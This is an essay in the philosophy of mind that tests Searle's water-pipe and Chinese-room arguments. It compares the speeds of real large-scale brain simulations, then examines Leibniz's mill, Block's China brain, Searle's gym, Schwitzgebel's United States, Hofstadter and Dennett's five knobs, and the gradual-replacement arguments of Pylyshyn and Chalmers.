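A blog post, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, reprints the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's account of a simulation he finished in 2005. The size of IBM's 2009 simulation is from Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), and its speed is from a survey, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a simulation on a Japanese supercomputer. The speed of the mouse cortex simulation that researchers ran in 2025 on Fugaku, another Japanese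 supercomputer, is from GeekWire. I converted the times for 2005 and 2013 into slow-down factors and left the others as reported.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 (history) | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | spiking neurons, fixed synapses | about 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 (history) | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | connections based on measurements of the cortex | 643 if each neuron fires once a second, more if they fire faster |
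| K computer, 2013 (history) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | random connections | 2,400 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 areas, with one square millimetre of each | about 15 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments per neuron | at most 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | simple neurons, fixed synapses | unknown |

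Izhikevich's simulation is the closest comparison to the man at the valves, because it ran a network the size of a human brain on only 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The man would need about 30 million years for the same second, since the network has ten times as many synapses as I've assumed for the water brain. According to acamedia.info's *large brain simulations*, Izhikevich's network simplified a more detailed model and left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that let a brain learn.

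The K computer, using 82,944 processors, took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1% the size of the brain's. Markus Diesmann, who led the work, predicted that the next generation of "exascale" supercomputers could simulate every neuron and synapse in a human brain. Thirteen years later, Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, run on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, an exascale machine in Shenzhen.

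We can't work out a slow-down factor from their paper. The main part of the computation took about 2,900 seconds in the largest run, but they don't state how much brain activity that covered. The factor would be about 2,900 if it covered one second of activity, or about 290 if it covered ten.

Golosio and colleagues projected a second run on this scale. They calculated that their method could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Their paper presents this as a projection, though Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had already demonstrated it. Their scaling tests used up to 1,024 graphics processors on another machine, enough for about 230 million neurons. For larger networks, they had a few processors build their own shares of the network, without simulating any activity.

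Better software can also cut the time. In JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, the researcher Susanne Kunkel explains that a new algorithm would speed up simulations on existing machines as well as future ones. One test case, with 0.52 billion neurons, had previously needed 28.5 minutes for each second of activity.

Small networks can even run faster than the brain. In 2022, engineers at the German research centre in Jülich did this with 80,000 neurons, about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Another system, neuroAIx, runs a similar piece of cortex 20 times faster than real time (a slow-down factor of one twentieth), according to the title of a paper cited in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026).

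### Why more detail takes longer

How hard a simulation is to run depends on how detailed each model neuron is, as well as how many neurons there are. Feng and colleagues used a standard simple model, in which a neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total gets high enough. The Fugaku team instead divided each neuron into a branching tree of hundreds of compartments to capture some of what happens inside the cell.

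Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex, told GeekWire that such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they're much smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review, has a more typical example, a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity. By my arithmetic, that's about 860 times slower than real time.

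If the self-acting water brain worked as well as I've assumed, it would therefore be faster than some real simulations of much smaller networks. But its valves are as simple as the simplest model neurons, and valves that copied everything inside a neuron would be bigger and presumably slower.

Simulating the brain in more detail would take the man far longer. If he turned one valve for each synaptic event in the mouse cortex, he'd need about 800 years to reproduce one second of activity. But Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that Fugaku performed 7.31 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second during the mouse simulation. If it kept up that rate for 32 seconds, a man doing one operation a second would need about 7 billion years to do the same work. My figure of 3 million years for a human brain depends on counting each synaptic event as a single step.

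### What the simulations leave out

All of these models omit features of real brains. Feng and colleagues leave out plasticity because they don't think there's enough biological evidence to model it reliably across a whole brain. The mouse cortex simulation doesn't include plasticity either. Arkhipov said it also lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) and a detailed representation of sensory input.

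More importantly, Searle's pipes are supposed to match a particular Chinese speaker's brain connection by connection, but the largest simulation doesn't copy anyone's synapses. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons to put in each small region and how likely the regions were to be connected. They drew synapse strengths and signal delays from statistical distributions. This gives the model roughly the right overall wiring, but no knowledge of Chinese or of restaurants.

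The large simulations also differ from Searle's system because they don't take in questions and give answers. The macaque model reproduces the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, and Feng and colleagues designed theirs to reproduce resting activity in people with and without epilepsy. The simulated nervous systems that do interact with a world are much smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one called BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of a worm's circuits for sensing and moving to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

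The researchers generally make modest claims. Izhikevich reported alpha and gamma rhythms, which are also found in real brains, but didn't suggest that his network understood or experienced anything. RIKEN said the K computer run was meant to test the software and the machine, not to give new insight into the brain. Feng and colleagues hope their simulator will help with epilepsy research and drug screening, and make no claim about minds.

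The Allen Institute's publicity piece *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* lists consciousness, along with Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy, among the things researchers might study with the mouse cortex model. That isn't a claim that the model is conscious. Arkhipov warned GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

So none of these runs tests Searle's claim. They show that computers can handle as many neurons and synapses as his example needs, but nobody has the measurements to copy one person's brain that way.

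### A language model worked by hand

The man could also go back to his room and work a modern language model by hand. These programs produce text one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, by calculating with a very large set of stored numbers called parameters. As a rule of thumb, each parameter in use takes one multiplication and one addition per word-piece. I'll assume 100 billion parameters in use, a round number not taken from any particular model. That makes about 200 billion steps, so at one step a second the man needs some 6,000 years for a single word-piece, and about 60,000 years for a ten-piece answer about the hamburger. This leaves out processing the story and the question, which would take him far longer than the answer. Fugaku can do over 400 quadrillion operations a second, a number that would take 12.7 billion years to count to at one a second, according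 to the Allen Institute. At that rate, it would finish the steps for one word-piece in half a millionth of a second. Each word-piece depends on the ones before it, so the man has to produce them in order, but much of the arithmetic for each one can happen at the same time. As with the valves, he could finish far sooner with other people sharing the work.

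## Leibniz's mill, Block's nation and Searle's gym

Sharing the valves among eight billion people would save Searle's man millions of years. Several philosophers have imagined crowds doing the work of a brain, and Leibniz imagined an enlarged thinking machine more than 200 years before any of them. In each case, we look at the parts and find it hard to believe that anything there thinks or feels. But the cases differ in how big the system is, whether its parts are people, and how far apart the parts are, so comparing them may show what causes our doubt.

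### Walking into a mind

In section 17 of the *Monadology*, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) asks us to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until we can walk inside it as if into a mill. We would find only parts working on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Leibniz infers that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine or any other compound.

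Leibniz assumes for the sake of argument that the machine perceives. The visitor can't find an explanation of how it does so, and Leibniz concludes that no mechanical explanation exists.

Critics dispute that last step. You could walk through an enlarged pocket calculator and see only electric charge moving about, but the calculator would still be adding. To see the addition, you'd need to know which charges stand for which numbers, and a visitor to an enlarged brain may lack a similar theory. Block mentions the scientist Haldane, who argued before anyone had discovered how genes are duplicated that no conceivable physical mechanism could do it. Block thinks Haldane was right about what people could conceive of at the time, but wrong to conclude that the mechanism wasn't physical instead of asking for better ideas.

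Leibniz could reply that we know what an explanation of adding looks like, but can't imagine what we'd have to learn about the brain's parts to see why it perceives anything. That's still a serious problem, but it applies equally to a brain of normal size, because enlarging the brain only lets the visitor in.

Enlarging the brain may still make the conclusion more tempting, because Leibniz doesn't mention speed. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide. Making it a metre wide would mean enlarging the brain 50 million times, to a length of about 7,500 km, more than half the width of the Earth. Signals would have to travel at the speed of light to cross the brain in the usual 25 milliseconds. If they kept their ordinary speed of about six metres a second, a visitor standing at a typical synapse would wait a year and a half between one signal and the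 next, so anyone imagining the place would probably picture it as dead.

### Crowds before Block

Early thought experiments of this kind used smaller crowds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published the story "The Game" in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing a small calculation on binary numbers from a neighbour and passing on the result. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character takes this to prove that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking isn't thinking.

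Translating one sentence takes much less than understanding a language, so a reader can agree that the stadium doesn't understand Portuguese without having any view about whether a crowd could. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis proposed a more demanding case, a giant robot whose inner workings are telephone lines and offices full of staff. If the staff carry out every function that a functionalist theory requires for pain, the theory implies that the robot is really in pain, whatever the staff themselves feel. Roger Penrose later imagined Searle's room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing.

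### A billion people with radios

Block's example, from 1978, is the best known of these crowds. It starts with a machine table, which lists what a system does for every combination of state and input. Block illustrates this with a Coke machine that charges ten cents. If you put in a nickel, it gives you nothing but goes into a second state, in which another nickel gets you a Coke. With two states and two kinds of coin, the table has four squares. According to the simplest version of functionalism, an enormous table of this kind describes you, and your mental states are states in the table.

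Block then imagines a body that looks like yours, with a hollow head full of little men:

1. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head.
2. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state, say G.
3. Each man looks after one square of the table. One of them has the job of acting only when the card reads G and light 17 comes on.
4. When that happens, he presses a button that sends a signal to the muscles, and changes the card to M.

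To make this more feasible, Block replaces the little men with the people of China, who then numbered about a billion. He imagines converting the Chinese government to functionalism, giving everyone a two-way radio linked to the artificial body, and displaying the state letters on satellites that everyone can see. The arrangement runs for an hour.

An hour is long enough because a system's organisation depends partly on what it *would* do. If the people would have responded correctly to any other input, they have your organisation during that hour, even if most of those inputs never arrive. This matters because only one square of the table applies at any moment. If each step takes a second, at most 3,600 people act during the hour, while the rest of the billion only watch the satellites.

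Later versions of Block's example often have each citizen play the part of one neuron. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each citizen phones the people on a list, and the pattern of calls copies the pattern of firing in somebody's brain. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter, also has one citizen for each neuron. This version is much closer to Searle's pipes than Block's own example is. It is the most familiar version, but Block found it the least clear. He says in a footnote that intuition "seems to founder" when a billion little men each simulate one neuron.

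### What Block doubts

Block is mainly concerned with conscious experience. He thinks that, at first glance, we can doubt whether the nation has any mental states at all, and especially whether it has qualia, the felt qualities of pains, itches and colours. A functionalist who identifies pain with a state of the machine table has to say that the nation is in pain whenever it's in that state, so if the nation then feels nothing, the theory is false.

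Block's doubts apply less to beliefs and memories. Suppose psychologists discover that remembering something consists in having a sentence-like object in storage, and a crowd copies our psychology in that much detail. If one of the people has stored such an object, Block says we may have reason to think the system remembers. So you could accept his whole argument and still hold that a suitably organised nation understands Chinese.

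Block supports the intuition with an argument, because brains seem just as unlikely to produce experience, and we know that they do. He points out that somebody designed the crowd to mimic us, so when the artificial body winces, we can explain the wince by the mimicry without assuming any pain.

He then appeals to the principle that we shouldn't accept a doctrine that leads to an absurd conclusion if we have no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no good reason to believe the doctrine, and no way of explaining the absurdity away. He allows that someone might find such an explanation, which would undermine his argument. A debunking argument would provide one by showing that the conclusion seems absurd only because of something irrelevant, such as the system's speed or size.

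### Too slow to play bridge

Block imagines someone objecting that the nation would work too slowly to notice ordinary events, so we couldn't converse or play bridge with it.

Block finds it "hard to see why the system's time scale should matter." He imagines intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until we watch time-lapse films that show them talking to one another. They might be saying that they can make sense of us only by slowing down their films of us. Block thinks that treating time scale as all-important is crudely behaviouristic, because it judges a mind by whether we can interact with it. He adds that even if he's wrong about this, his argument needs only the possibility of a head full of little men working at normal speed.

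The time-lapse films show that slowness can hide a mind, which helps Searle's critics as much as it helps Block. But a sped-up film of the Chinese nation would still show people with radios, and probably wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted that the nation feels pain. So slowness doesn't seem to explain most of the doubt about Block's example, though it may explain more of the doubt about water pipes.

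### Size, people or gaps

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* blames size. According to the chapter, we deny that the nation has a mind because it's so much bigger than we are that we can't see it as one cohesive piece of matter. An intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced things exchanging simple signals. Its philosophers might insist that there was no intelligence there, and they'd be wrong. (The chapter is defending the nation's beliefs and intelligence here, and leaves its feelings for later.)

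The microbe is in the same position as Leibniz's visitor, but we already know that the brain it's visiting has a mind. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who argues that the nation can't have a mind because we can't see one in it.

Size can't fully explain the doubt, though, because Block's first version puts little men inside a head. He treats this and the nation as variants of one system and has the same doubt about both. If most readers agree with him about the head, they must be reacting to something other than size. Gaps between the parts aren't an obvious explanation either, since men packed into a skull needn't be far apart.

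Perhaps it bothers us that the parts are people. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can consist of parts that could each feel pain on their own, because he wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block thinks the rule is arbitrary. If it forbids any part from feeling pain, it implies that a pregnant woman can't feel pain if her fetus can.

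He also gives a stranger counterexample, in which people smaller than electrons fly spaceships the size of our elementary particles in a way that makes the ships behave exactly like ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years you consist mostly of these ships and their crews. Block thinks you'd still feel pain, and hardly anyone would say that eating the food had gradually left you without a mind.

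So parts with minds of their own don't always stop us from attributing a mind to the whole. Block thinks it matters what the parts do. The tiny pilots leave your neurons working as before, whereas the men in the hollow head replace your neurons and perhaps your whole psychology. He suggests that our intuitions reflect the reasonable idea that minds like ours depend on workings like ours.

But the two cases also differ in that the second is about *you* and the change is gradual. Block says he can remove both features by supposing that your spouse has consisted of tiny pilots since birth, and he thinks the example works almost as well. It still involves an ordinary-looking person moving at an ordinary speed, and the pilots and their spaceships are too small to see.

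According to a review in *Mind* of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, the philosopher Michael Tye is confident that the crowd has no experiences, because it's much like a large corporation. He says there would surely be nothing wrong with dismantling it after an hour. The reviewer distrusts that "surely", and points out that people readily dehumanise those they see as different, so the crowd's strangeness may bias us against it. The reviewer also finds Block undecided. In one reply, Block says the crowd has no experiences because it lacks the biological mechanisms for them, but in another he says we have no conception of how to find out that it has them.

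### How many people it takes

A billion people would be far too few if each looked after one square of a machine table. In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Sayan (1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10^30,000,000 little men. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

Tables get this big because they need a separate square for every combination. A hundred million cells that can each be on or off have about 10^30,000,000 possible patterns. Using one person per neuron instead would take only about 86 billion people, but each would have to act much more often.

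The number shows that the crowd with radios we picture, and judge to feel nothing, couldn't do what Block describes, though it doesn't show that Block's functionalist is right.

### The gymnasium

By 1990 many researchers were building connectionist networks, in which many simple units work at the same time and pass signals, somewhat as neurons do. Searle's critics said that these networks don't follow rules for handling symbols, so the Chinese room doesn't apply to them. Searle replied in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990) by describing a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of the network's units and connections. With suitable adjustments, the gym gives correct answers in Chinese, yet nobody in it knows a word of the language. Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what any word means either.

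Churchland and Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a Machine Think?*, they first made the part-whole objection, then calculated how many people the simulation would need. They estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with over 1,000 connections. With one person per neuron and "a fleet-footed child" for every connection, the simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of over 10,000 Earths.

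A real gym couldn't hold enough people to simulate even a worm's nervous system with one person for each neuron and synapse. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so simulating it this way would take enough people to fill a small arena. Readers who judge that a few hundred men in a gym don't understand Chinese are probably right, but Searle needs a much larger system.

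Churchland and Churchland say the full crowd might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain". They think we should assume by default that it would think if given proper inputs, though they admit that their theory of how brains work may be wrong.

A crowd can be enormous without being very slow. At one person per square metre, 10¹⁴ people would cover about two thirds of the Earth's land, or a square 10,000 km on a side. A child running at five metres a second without resting would need 23 days to cross it. If the whole simulation slowed down in proportion, it would take about five years to answer the question about the hamburger. With Block's radios, though, a signal would cross the square in about 33 milliseconds, hardly longer than it takes to cross a real brain. The main delay would then be the people themselves. If each took a second to do what a neuron does in a hundredth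 of a second, the answer would take about three minutes.

Searle accepts that a big enough gym full of men might have mental features because of its size and complexity, but says this has "nothing to do with computation." One man working step by step can carry out any computation that the men in the gym can, so if he doesn't come to understand Chinese just by doing it, neither do they.

This argument rests entirely on the judgment about the man in the original room, so neither size nor the gym is relevant. A reader who gives the systems reply to the room can give it to the gym too. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think it matters how a system arrives at its answers, as well as which answers it gives. One man and a crowd can compute the same function in very different ways, so they don't think the room's failure shows that the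 crowd would fail too.

### The United States

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a crowd that already exists. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who think that everything, including the mind, is physical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A materialist should accept that rabbits are conscious, because their bodies and brains are a lot like ours.
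2. She should also accept that aliens who behave very much as we do are conscious, even if their insides are very different. Denying it would be prejudice in favour of Earth.
3. If she accepts oddly built aliens, she should accept groups whose members are spread out in space.
4. The rabbits show that a conscious being needn't be very clever, so she can't exclude a group just for being less intelligent than a person.

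The United States then looks like a candidate. In *New Paper in Draft*, a blog post about an early draft, Schwitzgebel (2012) says that the country responds to its surroundings in sophisticated, goal-directed ways, and that it reports on and criticizes itself. Its internal representations respond to the world, and no outside user assigned their meanings.

That last condition seems to exclude one of Block's other examples, in which a rich sheik manipulates Bolivia's economy until it has the same functional organisation as his own mind. The sheik can choose any economic quantities to stand for his thoughts. Block says that if anything in this debate is a fixed point, it's that Bolivia's economy couldn't have mental states. Schwitzgebel can agree with Block about this example without giving up his own argument about the United States.

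Schwitzgebel leaves open whether to accept that the country is conscious, reject materialism, look for a good reason to treat groups differently, or become more sceptical about this way of doing metaphysics.

The third step most challenges our intuitions about gaps. If an alien's brain could work with its parts a kilometre apart, it's hard to say why distance should matter as long as the signals arrive. A materialist could more plausibly object that the country's parts are people. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer proposed a principle for excluding groups. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the principle might not exclude all existing groups, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend in a strange way on the internal details of its members. He also called the principle ad hoc,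 which was Block's complaint about Putnam's rule.

Block's point about mimicry doesn't help here, since nobody designed the United States to imitate a person, but there is a similar reason for doubt. When the country publishes a report on its own failings, the officials who wrote it knew what it meant, so we can explain the report without supposing that the country has a mind as well. In Block's nation and Searle's gym, by contrast, none of the people know what the whole system is saying. Schwitzgebel could answer that neurons also explain everything a person says, and we don't conclude that the person has no mind. That's true, but neurons, unlike the officials, don't understand the sentences they help to produce.

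## Hofstadter and Dennett's five settings

The water pipes, Block's nation and Searle's gym differ from a brain in several ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference makes us doubt that they have minds. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to separate the differences. They reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), followed by a commentary in which they treat the Chinese room as one of a large family of thought experiments. You get a member of the family by choosing a setting for each of five "knobs":

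1. The material. It could be neurons and chemicals, water and pipes, paper with symbols on it, or toilet paper and stones.
2. The level of detail at which the simulation copies the brain. It could copy particles inside atoms, cells and synapses, or only the concepts and ideas that AI researchers work with.
3. The physical size. Hofstadter and Dennett assume that a network of water pipes could fit inside a thimble, and that any chemical process could take place on a large scale.
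4. The size and nature of the operator, who could be a person, a creature small enough to sit inside a neuron, or something that isn't alive.
5. The operator's speed, from millions of steps in a microsecond to one step every few seconds.

Hofstadter and Dennett list the settings for the Chinese room and for John Haugeland's case, and also describe an enlarged version of Haugeland's case. The row for the water pipes is based on Searle's own description.

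| Case | Material | Detail | Size | Operator | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | paper and symbols | concepts and ideas | a room | human-sized | one step every few seconds |
| Searle's water pipes | water and pipes | synapses | unspecified | human-sized | unspecified |
| Haugeland's case | neurons and chemicals | neuron firings | a brain | tiny | extremely fast |
| Enlarged brain | neurons and chemicals | neuron firings | the Earth | human-sized | human pace |

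Dennett calls this kind of thought experiment an "intuition pump", meaning one that magnifies one side of a question and so pushes the reader towards a particular answer. To show how Searle's settings do this, Hofstadter and Dennett suppose that the simulated Chinese speaker is a woman and the operator is a man. When each is asked whether they understand Chinese, she says yes in Chinese and he says no in English. Searle wants us to listen only to the man, which is easy because he is about our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed. Identifying with the woman is much harder because her answers arrive once a century, in symbols we can't read.

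This debunking argument plausibly explains why we might overlook the woman even if she existed, but it gives no reason to think that she does. Other settings can mislead us too. For example, we can easily forget about an operator who is too small to see and is inside the head of a woman who chats normally.

Hofstadter and Dennett allow that someone might think of more knobs. The number of operators is an obvious one because it greatly affects how long the water pipes take.

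### A tiny operator in a woman's head

The philosopher Haugeland replied to Searle's article when it first appeared. In his case, as Hofstadter and Dennett tell it, a real woman's neurons can no longer send neurotransmitters to one another. A tiny, very fast creature lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron is about to release neurotransmitters, he "tickles" the next neuron at the right synapse, and it responds as it would to the real chemicals. He moves between synapses in trillionths of a second, so he never falls behind. Her brain therefore works as if it were healthy, and she goes on talking as before. The question is whether she still understands what she says.

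Searle said that the woman understands Chinese, although the operator doesn't. Anyone who takes the operator's ignorance as decisive should say that she doesn't either. Searle wrote that her neurons have kept the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon." He added that if someone had to massage his head every morning to wake him up, that wouldn't show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness.

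Hofstadter and Dennett thought this answer committed Searle to the systems reply, because he was now listening to the woman and ignoring the operator. They matched her synapses to the bits of paper in the Chinese room, the whole arrangement of her brain to the program, and tickling a synapse to writing down a symbol.

Searle rejected this in his 1982 review of their book in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that if the operator fully restores the powers of her brain, she obviously understands Chinese. But her brain is a human brain, whereas according to the systems reply, a system made of any substance could have mental states.

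Searle is consistent here. In Block's terms, he has accepted the modest claim that a system can understand what its operator doesn't, but not the bold claim that the Chinese room understands. But he can no longer cite the ignorance of the man at the valves as evidence about whether the whole water system understands, so he has to explain what neurons have that pipes lack.

Matching the parts also overlooks a difference in what the two operators do. Each of the woman's neurons still adds up the signals it receives and fires or doesn't fire as a result, and Haugeland's operator only carries the outcome across the gap. Searle's man looks up in a program which valves to turn, and the water may contribute nothing. So you could accept that Haugeland's woman understands and deny that the operated water system does, without thinking that neurons are special. A closer match would be a water system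 in which tanks and floats add up the incoming flow, and a man carries each pulse from one tank to the next.

Searle's answer creates a problem for him, though. Releasing neurotransmitters is part of the brain's biochemistry, and he allows a creature's tickling to replace all of that release. His rule was that a simulation will reproduce the effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes instead of merely describing them, but he didn't say how low that level is.

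### A brain the size of the Earth

Next, Hofstadter and Dennett enlarge the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, with an operator the size of a person, and slow him down to a human pace. The size is a convenient one, because the gap at a synapse would be about 1.7 metres wide and a man could just about stand in it. (He'd be as slow as the man at the valves.)

Hofstadter and Dennett ask whether Searle would now want us to identify with the woman or with the operator. They don't guess his answer, but they think if the systems reply was convincing when the operator was tiny, it should still be convincing.

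They make the whole change in one jump. Here is the argument as a series of small changes:

1. The woman understands Chinese while the tiny operator passes on her signals.
2. If she understands Chinese with a brain of one size and speed, she still would if the brain and the operator were very slightly larger and slower.
3. Enough of these changes would produce a brain the size of the Earth, with a human-sized operator working at a human pace.
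4. So the woman with the Earth-sized brain understands Chinese.

Searle accepts (1), so he must reject (2) to avoid the conclusion. Arguments of this form can go wrong. Taking one coin from a rich man never seems to make him poor, but taking all of them does. Still, Searle's position would be stronger if he could explain why understanding should disappear at some point in the series.

Searle would have trouble saying this about speed. Suppose everything in the woman's head, including the operator, ran at half its normal speed. She'd talk slowly, but it's hard to see why she'd stop understanding what she said. Searle doesn't say that the brain's causal powers depend on its speed, and he'd need some evidence to claim that they do.

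The neurons have to slow down along with the operator. A neuron's built-up charge leaks away within a few hundredths of a second. If the operator alone slowed down, signals that used to arrive together would arrive too far apart to add up, and the brain would stop working. The fifth knob controls only the operator's speed, so Hofstadter and Dennett's version needs this correction.

Size gives Searle a much better reason to refuse. An ant as big as an elephant would collapse, because an animal's weight grows faster than the strength of its legs, and it doesn't matter that no single millimetre of growth was to blame. Neurons have a similar problem. The membrane around a nerve cell is two molecules thick. In a brain the size of the Earth it would be about 40 centimetres thick, and there are two ways to picture it:

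- The molecules stay their ordinary size. The membrane is then well over a hundred million molecules thick and couldn't do what a cell membrane does, so the neurons would lose their powers.
- The molecules grow as well. But no molecules like that exist, so the brain now consists of some new material that is merely organised like a brain, and Searle denies that organisation is enough.

Either way, Searle doesn't have to claim that size matters in itself to reject Hofstadter and Dennett's assumption that any chemical process could take place on a large scale.

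Hofstadter and Dennett could answer that this is only a thought experiment, and ask us to imagine neurons that somehow keep all their powers as they grow. Searle should then agree that the woman understands, however large and slow she becomes. But she is still made of neurons, so he can accept this and still say that water pipes are the wrong kind of material.

The argument is more of a problem for readers who share Searle's verdict but not his reasons. If you think the water pipes don't understand *because* they're big and slow, you should also think the woman with the enlarged brain doesn't understand, even if her neurons work perfectly. You can also turn the knobs the other way and picture the pipes inside a thimble, with an operator fast enough to answer at once. If they still don't seem to understand anything, your doubt isn't about size or speed.

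### From neurons to chips

In Pylyshyn's 1980 case, computer chips gradually replace your brain cells, which changes the material but not the size or speed. He found it astonishing that, on Searle's view, your words would lose their meaning during the replacement.

Hofstadter and Dennett quote Pylyshyn and complain that Searle gives no clear way to tell when the meaning has gone. Pylyshyn also asked what the right kind of stuff was supposed to be. Searle could choose whole neurons, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen, but somebody could simulate any of these using the wrong kind of stuff.

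Searle objected that Pylyshyn had misstated his view, and that he had never claimed to prove that a brain made of chips couldn't understand. He said it was an empirical question whether silicon could take over the work of damaged brain tissue, and denied only that the chips would understand *just because* they ran the right program. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he again said he hadn't shown that "only systems made of neurons can be conscious."

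This is a good answer to Pylyshyn because it lets Searle accept that the person with the silicon brain understands. Searle said the claim that water pipes lack the brain's powers was also empirical, though he thought it was evident.

Chalmers developed gradual replacement into a more careful argument, about conscious experience instead of understanding. Suppose that someone is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and that a robot with a silicon brain has exactly the same functional organisation. The argument goes like this:

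1. Suppose the robot has no experiences at all.
2. We can imagine a series of cases between the person and the robot, with one more neuron replaced by a chip in each.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades away gradually.
4. It's implausible that it disappears suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then wipe out an entire field of experience.
5. It's also implausible that it fades. Someone in the middle of the series would have only faint experiences of the game, but would sincerely insist that they were as vivid as ever.
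6. So the robot probably does have experiences, and they are as vivid as the person's.

Chalmers has a companion argument against the idea that the robot's experiences might be different from ours. In it, a switch connects your brain either to one of its own circuits or to a silicon copy. If the copy produced a different experience of colour, flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance" before your eyes, yet you'd never notice, because everything else in your brain would work as before.

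Schwitzgebel raises what he calls the audience problem in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers's argument is meant for people who doubt that silicon systems are conscious, and they have no reason to trust someone who is half silicon when she says her experiences are vivid. The chips do whatever the neurons would have done, so she would say this whether or not it was true.

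Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so mistaken about her own experience, so he could reply that he isn't asking anyone to take her word for it. But the doubter may not accept that she is still rational in the required sense, or that she still has ordinary beliefs about her experience. So the argument should appeal most to people who, unlike Searle, already expect a functional copy of a person to have beliefs, whatever it's made of.

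Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is consistent with the view that only systems made of neurons and similar cells can in fact be conscious, because the laws of nature might not allow any other material to have the right organisation. The principle could therefore be true even if no water machine could ever be conscious.

A water valve that takes up a litre can't replace a neuron in anyone's skull, and it would respond much too slowly to keep up with the neurons around it. But a brain the size of the Earth has enough room for such valves, and if everything in it has slowed down, they can keep up. So you could enlarge and slow the woman's brain first, and then replace her neurons one at a time with tanks and floats that respond to signals in the same way. Pipes could carry the signals. The result would be the self-acting water system, which needs no operator.

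This gives us a series of small changes from a Chinese speaker to a set of water pipes. Searle can object when the brain starts to grow or when the first tank replaces a neuron. The changes in size and speed make the replacement easier to imagine, but they aren't evidence that a tank can reproduce what matters about a neuron.

### Memorising a mind

Hofstadter and Dennett also accuse Searle of hiding how large the program would have to be. He starts with a program like Schank's, which answers simple questions about a few subjects. Working through even that program by hand would take days, weeks or months of terrible boredom. He then switches to a vastly more complex program, one that can pass for a native speaker, without mentioning the difference.

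Hofstadter and Dennett think Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the man memorises everything, is worse still. A program that could talk like a person would contain "the entire mind and character" of someone as complex as a human being. Most of us struggle to memorise a paragraph, but this man has to memorise millions or billions of pages of symbols and recall any of them instantly. If readers thought about that, they say, they'd see that nearly all of the understanding must be in the symbols rather than in the man.

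Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that this was "quite true, but also quite irrelevant". Even with a super memory and a super intelligence, he argued, the man would still have only rules for handling symbols and no way to learn what they mean.

Searle is right that a thought experiment can include an impossible person. Hofstadter and Dennett use one themselves, Haugeland's operator, who would have to travel faster than light to reach every synapse in time. But that case doesn't depend on what it's like to be the operator, whereas Searle's depends entirely on what it's like to be the person in it. Searle insisted that it's a plain fact, not an intuition, that he doesn't understand Chinese. That is true of the real Searle, who never memorised a billion pages, but we know much less about what a being with that kind of memory would understand.

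Hofstadter and Dennett go too far when they place the understanding in the symbols. A telephone directory has many symbols but doesn't understand anything. The size of the program suggests at most that the man contributes very little to any understanding in the room.

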